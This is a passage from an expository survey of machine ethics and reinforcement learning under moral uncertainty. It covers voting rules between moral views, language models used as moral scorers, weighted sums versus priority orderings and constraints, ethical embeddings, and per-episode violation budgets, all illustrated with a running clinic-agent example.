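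Their second rule, variance voting, takes the votes directly from the scores, so the voters can't vote tactically. It gives the views equal variance, as in the clinic, but averages that variance over all the situations the agent meets. If the agent instead rescaled the scores for a single choice between two options, every view's scores would become 1 and −1, and the view with more credence would win regardless of the stakes. With the variance averaged over many values of X, the agent switched more readily as X grew. It also chose the compromise in the second grid when the credences were fairly close.

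Applying this rule to a sequence of actions raises a problem that a single choice does not. An action's value depends on what the agent will do next, and no single view determines that. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore estimated an action's value under each view by assuming that the agent would follow the compromise policy from then on. Assuming that it would follow one view alone would make that view's estimates too optimistic.

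Under variance voting, adding an option the agent never takes can change its choice between the others, a fault that Nash voting avoided. In a third grid, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that scored −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one. It never did, but it often did nothing where it would have switched without that option. Doomsday greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so scaling shrinks the utilitarian gap between switching and not switching. In a single decision with ten people on the track, adding doomsday raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches from 0.5 to about 0.77.

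The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose the agent could publish the driver's notes online, which scores −10 on the welfare view and −200 on the confidentiality view. Both views rank this below asking and notifying. But adding this option increases the variance of the confidentiality scores so much that the agent now notifies instead of asking, even though notifying is the greater breach of confidence. An engineer could delete any option that is worse than another on every view, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would cover more complicated cases.

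Ecoffet and Lehman connect these trade-offs to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that a voting rule without an element of chance cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless it always follows one predetermined voter. Variance voting respects unanimity, and they suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options. Averaging scores on a genuine common scale does both, because it uses comparisons between voters that Arrow's theorem excludes. The theorem is a good reason to look for a common scale before voting.

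### Language models as moral scorers

In the trolley grids, the researchers wrote every moral score by hand. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get the scores from a language model. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on its task alone. It then gives a written description of each situation to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, under five prompts that represent consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each prompt, the model outputs a degree of belief that each available action is best. AMULED combines the five sets of beliefs into a reward for further training, and penalises the agent for departing too far from its original behaviour.

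AMULED combines the views using a method from engineering that merges readings from several sensors. The basic version multiplies the views' beliefs for each option and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the beliefs for silence, asking and notifying were 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6 under the welfare view, and 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 under the confidentiality view, the combined beliefs would be about 0.16, 0.67 and 0.16. Before multiplying, AMULED gives less weight to any view that conflicts with the others.

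A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, so it makes sense to discount it, but a moral view in the same position may just be unpopular. Combining beliefs about which action is best also leaves out the stakes, because a belief of 0.9 that an action is best does not indicate how bad the alternatives are.

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk and should soothe five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. AMULED did nearly as well as a hand-written reward. Its mistakes came mostly from poor spatial reasoning. The model sometimes sent the robot through a sleeping baby when an equally short route was clear. When the researchers told the model to act as a moral agent, without naming any theory, the robot woke more babies and soothed fewer.

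The other task was to drive along a five-lane road, avoid collisions and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about ten and had about four collisions. AMULED rescued more. An agent trained with a hand-written reward rescued still more, but had excessive collisions and lane changes.

Dubey and colleagues also compared their combination method with a majority vote, the highest single belief, and a plain average. Across 50 runs of each, their method did best on most of the moral goals, though not on staying in lane. But the researchers had chosen those goals in advance, and soothing babies and rescuing people are good on almost any moral view. The tests show that a language model can supply usable moral rewards, but they provide much less evidence about which rule is best when moral views conflict, as they do in the clinic.

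### How people judge compromises

If theory does not settle the choice of rule, designers could find out which compromises people prefer. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding scores with multiplying them, which is Nash bargaining with a fixed fallback. American participants read about three equally large groups and three health proposals, then chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. Adding favours the first proposal, by 203 to 153, while multiplying favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

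When the highest sum and the highest product belonged to different proposals, most people chose the one with the highest product. Without charts, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Most people still chose the product when they saw a bar chart in which the largest total area represented the highest sum, with 165 answers matching the product and 26 the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable, because when one proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing.

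Moore and colleagues found that the methods disagreed in about 17% of randomly generated scenarios, 15% of cases in a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and under 1% of cases in a well-known set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the clinic, the methods agree if the fallback is the lottery between the two views, because asking then has both the highest sum and the highest product.

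Moore and colleagues suggest that their methods could also be used to study conflicts between moral views within one person. But their participants were dividing benefits between groups of people, and many probably thought it unfair for one group to get almost nothing. No one is treated unfairly when an agent with a credence of 0.4 in the confidentiality view acts against it. If the 0.4 is instead the share of a town's residents who hold that view, real people are on the losing side, and the participants' preference for an even compromise is a good reason to multiply.

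## Combining the moral objective with the agent's task

The clinic agent averages over its two moral views and gives silence a moral score of −12, asking −6.4 and notifying −11. The same options score 10, 6 and 4 on its task objective. Silence is best for the task but asking is best morally, so even if the designers are satisfied with the moral scores, the agent still needs a rule for combining the two objectives.

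### Pareto dominance

Designers can rule out some options before deciding how much morality should count. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the definition for policies. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i, then π′ dominates π when

Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every i, and Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for at least one i.

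Asking dominates notifying because it scores higher on both objectives (6 against 4, and −6.4 against −11). The agent therefore has no reason to notify, however much weight it gives to morality. Neither silence nor asking dominates the other, so both are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option dominates.

This result depends on first merging the two moral views. If the agent treated the task, welfare and confidentiality as three separate objectives, notifying would score 4, −5 and −20, and no other option would dominate it, because none scores as well on welfare.

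### Weighted sums, priority orderings and constraints

The choice between silence and asking depends on how much task success can make up for a moral loss, which the designers have to decide. In a weighted sum, the agent multiplies the moral score by a fixed weight w and adds the task value.

| Option | Task value | Moral score | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | −12 | 4 | −2 |
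| Ask the driver's leave | 6 | −6.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Notify the employer | 4 | −11 | −1.5 | −7 |

Staying silent scores 10 − 12w and asking scores 6 − 6.4w. These are equal at w = 4 / 5.6, or about 0.71, so the agent stays silent below that weight and asks above it. A weighted sum trades task success against moral loss at a fixed rate, so enough task success can compensate for any moral loss. For example, the agent asks when w = 1, but it would stay silent if the task value of silence rose from 10 to 12.

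A weighted sum also can't select every option on the Pareto front. Suppose the agent could wait a day before deciding, which scores 8 on the task and −9.5 morally. No other option dominates waiting. But silence has a higher total than waiting whenever w is below 0.8, and asking does whenever w is above about 0.65, so no weight makes the agent wait. Tossing a coin between silence and asking would give better average scores than waiting, 8 and −9.2, but each driver would get the outcome of only one of the two.

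In a priority ordering with morality first, the agent compares options by their moral scores and uses the task only to break ties. Asking has the best moral score, so the agent asks. This method assumes that no amount of task success can make up for even the smallest moral loss. If another option were worth 1,000 to the task and scored −6.41 morally, the agent would still ask. Because precise scores rarely tie, the task might hardly ever affect what the agent does.

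A common remedy is to treat all moral scores above some threshold as equally good. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compared an ordering with such a threshold to a weighted sum in a version of Pac-Man where eating ghosts earns points but breaks a rule. A theorem prover used a set of written norms to determine whether each move was forbidden, and the agent received a punishment if it was. Both methods produced the same policy. They should agree when the agent can avoid every violation and the weight is large enough to make it do so.

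With a constraint, the agent picks the best option for the task among those whose moral score is no worse than a set limit. With a limit of −12, the agent stays silent. If the limit is −10, asking is the only option left. Using a constraint means ignoring moral differences on the acceptable side of the limit and never letting a task gain justify crossing it. If the limit were −5, every option would fail and the agent would need another rule. In such cases, the "lesser evil" component of Neufeld's rule-checking program recommends the option that breaks the norms least.

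The agent's choices also depend on whether the limit applies to each decision or to the average of many. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use the average. Suppose the clinic agent meets many drivers like this one and its moral score must average at least −10. It can then stay silent about 64% of them and ask the rest, for a moral average of just above −10 and a task average of 8.56. That is higher than the 6 it would get by always asking, but the moral score is below −10 for each driver it stays silent about.

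### The case for several objectives

Peter Vamplew and others have long argued that agents should keep their objectives separate until they act. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. They showed that one can write these frameworks as utility functions, but objected to the usual practice of reducing everything to one number. One objection was that an agent trained on a weighted sum is very sensitive to the scale of its task rewards. A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, but under a weighted sum it will steal if the saving is large enough compared with the penalty.

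The dispute widened in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to produce every kind of intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that this argument, like Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, assumes the reward can be a single number.

The clinic case gives each side some support. A single number can reproduce any one choice. For example, a weight of 1 makes the agent ask. But an agent that stores only the totals of −2, −0.4 and −7 can't respond sensibly if the clinic gets busier, and the staff can't tell from those totals that silence is both the most useful option and the morally worst one.

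### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour

Designers who want to train an agent on a single reward can try to give the moral objective a weight so large that the agent never sacrifices it for the task. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that such a weight exists under certain conditions and showed how to calculate it. They call the procedure an *ethical embedding*.

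Their moral reward has two parts. A normative reward R_N, which is never positive, penalises violations of moral requirements. An evaluative reward R_E, which is never negative, rewards praiseworthy acts. The purpose of the division is to stop an agent from collecting rewards for good deeds while ignoring its duties. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy does better on either part. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also does best on the task among all the ethical policies. If R₀ is the task reward, the agent trains on

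R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E).

The theorem is that if at least one ethical policy exists, then for some positive weight w, every policy that maximises R is ethical-optimal. The proof relies on the environment being finite, so that there are only finitely many deterministic policies to consider. Each unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one on the moral objective, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. The largest of these weights is enough for every unethical policy.

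To find the weight, the designers' algorithm takes three steps:

1. It computes every policy that is best for some value of w.
2. It picks out the policies in this set that are best on both moral rewards.
3. It solves a set of inequalities for a w at which these policies beat all the others from every starting state.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid game. Rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the rubbish at another agent, for a normative reward of −10, or push it into a bin, for an evaluative reward of +10. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, and every other step gives −1. Later rewards count for less, so the expected totals are smaller than the plain sums of these rewards.

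| Policy | Task | Normative | Evaluative | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set w to 0.71, and an agent trained with a standard learning method duly took the rubbish to the bin. (The clinic agent's threshold is also about 0.71, but this is a coincidence.)

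An ethical policy exists only if one policy is best on both moral rewards at once. This condition is stronger than the principle that "ought" implies "can", to which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare it. Suppose the clinic agent earned praise for protecting passengers, could protect them only by notifying the employer, and incurred a penalty for any breach of confidence. Then no policy would be best on both rewards, and the theorem would not apply. The definition of an ethical-optimal agent is also demanding, because it requires the agent to perform as many praiseworthy acts as it can, even if this cuts its task value from 2.27 to 0.59. Most people think that some praiseworthy acts go beyond duty and are therefore optional.

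If the task value of silence rose to 30, the clinic agent would ask only if the weight were above 4.29, so the designers would have to recalculate it. The designers also need to know the environment well enough to calculate the value of each policy. The agent, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out, has to learn a policy that is close enough to the best one. Finally, the method takes the moral rewards as given, so it guarantees that the agent will follow them even if they are wrong.

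An ethical embedding is a priority ordering implemented as a weighted sum, since the weight has to be large enough to prevent any trade. Its practical advantage is that ordinary learning methods can use it. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the guarantee to several agents learning in the same environment.

### The axiom that a priority ordering gives up

Is it rational to refuse every trade? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seems to imply that it isn't, because it represents the preferences of a rational agent by a single number. The theorem has four axioms:

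- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, then it ranks p at least as high as r.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers p to q, it still prefers p to q when it has the same chance of getting some third gamble instead of either.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks q between p and r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

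A priority ordering violates only continuity. In the case of the three drugs, partial relief was as good as a 95% chance of a perfect cure and a 5% chance of death. If Jill gave avoiding death strict priority, she would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of death to get a better result for John's skin, so no mixture of cure and death would be exactly as good as partial relief.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, one can always represent them by a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. His theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, add an axiom that fixes the length at two. Their "Safety First" axiom says that one outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. They keep continuity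 for the gambles that are entirely safe. Any gamble then consists of a probability of safety, α, and a gamble p over what happens if all is safe, and the agent ranks

The pair (α, p) ranks at least as high as (β, q) if and only if α > β, or α = β and p is at least as good as q.

If a crash were the catastrophic outcome for the clinic agent, and its probability were 0.0010 if the agent stayed silent and 0.0009 if it asked, the agent would ask, however much silence was worth to the clinic. If both probabilities were 0.0010, the agent would choose based on its task.

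Shakerinava and colleagues then extend the result to sequences of events. They assume that what has already happened doesn't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except that after some events the agent has nothing further to care about. The reward for each event becomes a list of numbers instead of a single number. They prove that in a finite problem with suitable discounting, some fixed policy that never chooses at random is best from every starting state. Ordinary Markov decision processes also have such a policy, so an agent can give up continuity and keep this property.

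Constraints on averages don't preserve this property. With such a constraint, the best policy may need to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that constraints violate independence as well as continuity. The clinic agent shows how a constraint can violate independence. With a limit of −10, it prefers asking to silence, since silence breaks the limit. Now suppose there is only an even chance that the driver will turn up, and that both scores are 0 otherwise. A plan to stay silent has an average moral score of −6, which is within the limit, and an average task value of 5, compared with 3 for a plan to ask. So the agent plans to stay silent, but switches to asking if the driver arrives.

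By this standard, a priority ordering is more coherent than a constraint on averages. But as with a constraint that has strict priority, the agent will sacrifice any amount of good for a slightly lower risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that priority orderings are appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

They also observe that a single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. This explains how an ethical embedding can imitate a priority ordering even though no single number can represent such an ordering in general. A finite environment has a smallest moral gap between the best policies and the rest, and a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any task gain. If moral scores can be arbitrarily close, no weight is large enough to prevent every trade of moral loss for task gain. With a weight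 of 1,000, for example, an agent would accept a moral loss of 0.001 for a task gain of 2.

### Violations that an average hides

An ethical embedding and a constraint on averages both judge a policy by its expected results over many runs, so good conduct in one run can offset bad conduct in another. Suppose two agents each work ten shifts at the clinic. The first commits one minor breach of confidence on every shift, and the second commits none on eight shifts and five on each of the other two. Both average one breach per shift. If a shift scores 10 when it has at most one breach and 0 otherwise, scoring the average number of breaches gives both agents 10. Scoring each shift and then averaging the scores gives the first agent 10 and the second 8.

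In general, if G stands for the totals from one run, such as its task return and its number of violations, and u is a utility function over those totals, the two methods maximise

u(E[G]), the utility of the average, or E[u(G)], the average of the utilities.

The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum, but they can differ when u has another form, such as one with a limit in it.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested whether the difference matters in practice. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and fighting creatures, on three dilemmas in which breaking a rule earns points. In *No Killing*, the agent may not kill harmless animals such as cows, which are easy food, but it can grow plants instead. In *Sustainability*, it may harvest at most eight units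 of wood per episode. In *Proportional Force*, it may not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training:

- The agent receives a fixed penalty for each violation, and in some versions the episode ends after one or more of them.
- The agent maximises a weighted sum of the game's points and the penalties, with a range of weights.
- The agent has a limit on its average number of violations. The training program raises the penalty when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.
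- The agent has a budget for each episode. With a budget of one, its utility is roughly its points minus 1 for a single violation, but it loses all its points if it commits a second.

Singh and colleagues trained the last kind of agent by rewarding each step according to how much it changed the utility of the episode so far, and they let the agent see its running totals. An episode with 34 points and one killing was therefore worth 33, while one with 34 points and two killings was worth about −2.

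The researchers did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, then put every agent in the same environment without penalties and counted all its violations. An agent trained only on points scored 37.05 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of *No Killing* episodes. With every method, bringing killings close to zero lowered that score by about a sixth. No method was better than the others on average points and average violations, but Singh and colleagues found differences when they compared single episodes of agents with similar scores.

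| Agent in *No Killing* | Average points | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

A weighted-sum agent that could see its running totals didn't reproduce the result, so the improvement came from the objective, not the extra information.

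The contrast with the weighted sum is weak evidence, because that agent scored a point more than the others and committed violations at nearly twice their average rate, so it would be expected to have more bad episodes. The agent with a limit on its average is a fairer comparison, because its average rate was almost the same as that of the agent with a budget. The difference between these two was small, with bad episodes making up 1.3% of the total for the agent with a limit on its average and 0.4% for the agent with a budget. It was much larger in *Sustainability*, where the first exceeded one violation in 55% of episodes and the second in 10%. But the researchers consider *Sustainability* a weaker test in other respects, partly because one of its training runs collapsed. *Proportional Force* was not very informative, because even the agent trained only on points almost never attacked from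 a distance.

Singh and colleagues also tried learning the utility function from examples of better and worse episodes instead of writing it down. In *Proportional Force*, no example contained more than one violation, and the learned function sometimes scored an episode with three violations higher than an episode with one. An agent trained only on minor violations can't learn how much worse a grave one is.

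Judging each episode separately is appropriate when good conduct in one episode can't undo harm in another, as with the clinic's drivers. Within an episode, the agent can still offset a violation with points as long as it stays within its budget. The effect of a budget depends on how the designer groups the agent's decisions into episodes. A budget of one breach per shift allows hundreds in a year, while a budget of one per year might be used up in January. Grouping also mattered for the rule that allowed silence about two drivers when they were considered one at a time but forbade it when they were considered together.

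### When conduct counts as moral

An agent could break no rules simply because its task never gave it a reason to. Knoks and Slavkovik turn their demand for a distinct moral reward function into a test: a learning agent's conduct is moral insofar as it comes from a policy that is best by that function. The clinic agent's scores of −12, −6.4 and −11 provide such a function, so we can say that it acts morally if it asks, and that it acts immorally for the sake of its task if a weight of 0.5 makes it stay silent.

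By contrast, Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the test can't classify the behaviour of a Pac-Man agent that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built in 2019. The agent learned one policy from demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoided eating ghosts and another from the game's points, and a separate component chose which policy to follow at each moment. The rewards behind the first policy already mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts. Nothing in the system represented morality alone, so neither policy could be called moral or immoral, even if Pac-Man never ate a ghost.

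Without a separate moral score, an observer can't tell whether Pac-Man left a ghost alone because of the penalty or because the nearest dots were in the other direction, and so can't predict what it will do on a different board. The test is seriously limited, however, because it checks only whether a moral standard is present. A designer could write a reward function that favours persecution, call it moral, and build an agent that maximises it. Somebody still has to judge whether the function represents morality correctly.

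Knoks and Slavkovik also object to giving each act only one moral number, because an act is usually good in some respects and bad in others. In their example, which is about self-interest, smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, while going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. A single reward for each act doesn't show these separate reasons. The clinic staff would likewise need the −8 for welfare and the −4 for confidentiality to explain the choice to the driver, but the agent's reward for asking is only the combined figure, −6.4.

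They therefore prefer the approach in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent several ethical values in a strict order of priority. Its main example uses safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement stands for the agent's own task. Different orderings lead to different behaviour.

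Knoks and Slavkovik have two criticisms of this design. The first is that achievement isn't really a moral value, so ranking it above comfort trains the agent to put its task before part of morality. The second is that a fixed ranking makes one value more important than another in every situation. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning, the child's welfare matters more than the promise, but in other situations the promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

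Suppose that breaking the promise has a badness score of 10 and the child's death a score of 1,000, and that on another evening breaking the promise would spare a stranger a short wait with a score of 1. An agent that ranks welfare first breaks its promise on both evenings. An agent that ranks promises first keeps its promise on both and lets the child drown. A weighted sum with equal weights gives the sensible answer each time because it takes account of how much is at stake. The criticism is therefore a reason to allow some trade-offs between moral values, even if one rejects trade-offs between morality and the task. But equal weights would also go wrong if the friend had obtained the promise by deceit and it no longer counted for much. The agent would then need to adjust the promise's score or weight.

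### Rankings that change with context

One reply to the criticism is to keep strict rankings but let them vary by context. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, assign each state of the environment to a context with its own ranking of the objectives. Their example is a car with three objectives. In busy urban areas, it puts pedestrian safety first. On a highway, it puts travel time first, because pedestrians are rarely there. In a construction zone, it puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, then pedestrian safety, then travel time.

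The planning method first computes the best policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then uses each policy only in the states that belong to its context. The combined policies can fail, for instance if the policy for one area sends a robot into the next and the policy there sends it back. The method therefore checks for states from which the robot could never reach its goal. If it finds any, it recomputes the policies, beginning with the least important context involved and leaving the more important ones unchanged for as long as possible.

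Rustagi and colleagues tested this on simulated versions of an underwater robot, a taxi and a warehouse robot. When they told the agent which context each state belonged to, it reached its goal in every trial. Without the repair step, it did so in 88%, 95% and 83% of trials, respectively. When the agent instead inferred the contexts from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert, it reached its goal in about 97% of trials with the underwater robot and 96% with the warehouse robot, but only 63% with the taxi, where the results varied widely.

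A contextual ranking can put welfare above promises when a child is drowning and promises above welfare when a stranger would have to wait. However, the ranking is still absolute within each context. If a stranded driver were walking along the highway, the car would rank its travel time above that person's safety until somebody defined a context for stranded drivers. When a state fits more than one context, the method uses the one that comes highest in a fixed ranking of contexts. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the contexts and the order of priorities within each is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

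The method also assumes that the agent can tell which context it is in. The clinic's designers might put welfare first when a driver is a danger to passengers and confidentiality first otherwise. The agent has a credence of 0.2 that the driver is ill, and it would have to decide whether that makes him a danger, much as GRACE had to decide whether harm was foreseeable. If so, the agent notifies the employer, because notifying has the best welfare score. If not, it stays silent, because silence has the best confidentiality score. It doesn't ask permission in either context, although asking has the best moral score when the agent averages the two views.

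## Whether the factual and moral parts can be kept apart

Almost every calculation about the clinic has multiplied the agent's credence that the driver is ill by its credence in a moral view. That is legitimate only if the two are independent. For every factual claim f and every moral view m, the agent's credences must satisfy

P(f | m) = P(f),

so that supposing the welfare view to be correct would leave the chance of illness at 0.2. It follows that learning about the driver's health would leave the agent's credence in the welfare view at 0.6. The agent's credences must also be independent of its task. If the clinic got busier and silence became worth 30 instead of 10, neither the 0.2 nor the 0.6 should change.

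These conditions apply to credences, so moral scores may still depend on the facts. For example, silence can score −100 if the driver is ill and 0 if the driver is healthy. When the conditions hold, designers can replace the agent's medical knowledge without changing its ethics. The agent can also average over the driver's health and the moral views in either order, and silence scores −12 both ways.

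### When the facts depend on which moral view is right

Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, points out that writers on moral uncertainty tacitly treat it as "quarantined" from uncertainty about facts, and gives everyday reasons to think it isn't. In one example, Ulrikke is wise and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. She is probably at the homeless shelter if the worthiest cause is relieving poverty, or with the local communists if it is the workers' revolution. Someone who trusts her judgment but doesn't know her opinions should therefore revise their guess about where she is whenever they change their mind about which cause is worthiest.

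In Podgorski's main example, an angel brings Heloise a birthday present and tells her that opening it will be very good. The angel is honest and knows exactly what is good. Heloise hears a squeal from the box and can tell that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped. Heloise has a credence of 0.5 in each theory and, as a result, 0.5 in each creature. A second case is the same except that an equally honest and knowledgeable devil brings the box and tells her that opening it will be very bad.

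If Heloise averages over the creatures first, opening the box scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on either theory. Leaving it closed scores 0, so she should refuse the angel's present as well as the devil's. That is plainly wrong. If Theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. Podgorski's repair is to use the factual credences that Heloise would have if each theory were true:

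EC(a) = Σ P(T) × [Σ P(o | a and T) × V(o on T)], summed over theories T and outcomes o.

The angel's present now scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the devil's scores −2. When facts and theories are independent, the formula gives the same results as ordinary expected choiceworthiness.

The clinic agent could make Heloise's mistake. Suppose it learns that a doctor who has seen the driver's scan decided to say nothing. The agent trusts this doctor's medical and moral judgment, though not completely. It thinks that if the driver were ill and the welfare view correct, the doctor would have said nothing with probability 0.25. In the other three cases silence was the best choice, and the agent is certain that the doctor would have chosen it.

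| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Driver ill, welfare view correct | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Driver ill, confidentiality view correct | 0.08 | 0.088 |
| Driver well, welfare view correct | 0.48 | 0.527 |
| Driver well, confidentiality view correct | 0.32 | 0.352 |

The agent's credence that the driver is ill is now 0.121, and its credence in the welfare view is 0.560. If it stores only those two numbers, it scores silence at 0.560 × 0.121 × (−100), or about −6.8. Asking scores −6.2, so the agent asks. But silence does harm only in the top row, so its true score is −3.3 and the agent should stay silent. A scan would now also be evidence about the moral question. If it showed that the driver was ill, the agent's credence in the welfare view should fall to about 0.27, because a good judge had seen the same scan and said nothing.

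Podgorski uses the two presents against philosophers such as Weatherson and Hedden, who hold that only factual uncertainty affects what someone ought to do. Heloise's credences about the creatures are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those credences must treat the presents alike. These philosophers could instead use the credences Heloise would have if the true moral theory were correct, but Podgorski gives a counterexample. Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, though in fact only pleasure and suffering matter. Tom, who believes the truth, suggests stealing a book that they both think contains all moral truths. Tom will go on a rampage if the book contradicts him, and Huck expects that it will. Yet if the true theory is correct, the book will almost certainly agree with Tom, so Huck should steal it under the modified rule, even though nothing he believes could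 make sense of doing so.

Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, accepts that descriptive uncertainty can depend on normative uncertainty but denies that this refutes Weatherson and Hedden. Heloise also knows who brought the box and what they told her. Since she is certain that the angel is honest, she can value opening the box at 1 without thinking about creatures or theories. Similarly, suppose a friend offers you a pie that is either delicious, worth 1, or full of exploding ink, worth −2. If your friend is nice to you 90% of the time, the pie's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and you don't need to work out which of the bakery's pies is the prank.

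"Opening this will be very good" is hardly a purely factual message, however, and Robinson gives harder cases. Tia doesn't know whether she may give her child a serum that doubles intelligence, and she believes that a new superintelligent AI would answer any question truthfully. Her doubt about how the AI would answer this one looks factual, but it is really her moral doubt. Robinson suggests classifying doubts by their source, so that a doubt is moral if it is, or results from, uncertainty about a fundamental moral fact. To deliver an urgent message to someone like Ulrikke, you need only the probability that she is at the shelter. Your moral credences helped to produce that probability, but Robinson counts them as irrelevant to the decision because the best decision procedure doesn't use them.

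Robinson's definitions may rescue a claim about what people ought to do, but a programmer still has to store the connection between the factual and moral parts somewhere. A design that keeps 0.121 and 0.560 as two independent numbers can't represent that connection. The agent can still have separate factual and moral variables if it holds a credence in illness for each moral view (here 0.059 if the welfare view is correct and 0.2 if the confidentiality view is), as a joint model like that of Abel and colleagues allows.

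### When circumstances change the weight of a moral view

An agent's credences in moral theories can also depend on facts. Szabo and Modgil argue that surveys measure people's support for moral theories in simplified dilemmas, and that an agent should adjust those credences to its circumstances. A theory that judges acts by their consequences deserves less weight when the agent can't predict consequences well, and so does a theory made of rules in situations that its writers didn't foresee. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park shouldn't stop an ambulance.

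Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. The robot's computer is too weak to forecast reliably whether the blockade will continue. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which it should calculate the consequences of each act, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which it should follow rules where they exist and calculate otherwise.

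For each room, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in each theory by a reliability figure, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Every calculation gets a reliability of 0.1. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, so its judgment of the right room gets a reliability of 1. The adjusted weights for the left room are 0.06 to 0.04, the same ratio as the original credences. For the right room, they are 0.06 to 0.4.

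| | Act utilitarianism: score | Act utilitarianism: weight | Two-level utilitarianism: score | Two-level utilitarianism: weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room (insulin) | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right room (patient) | 0 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes right. This can happen because the scores overlap, with two-level utilitarianism giving the right room 3 and act utilitarianism giving the left room only 1. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can reverse a unanimous ranking whenever scores overlap in this way and circumstances can shift the weights freely for each act. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. In 1973, four of the six largest departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted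 women at a higher rate than men. The university as a whole admitted women at a lower rate, because a larger share of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

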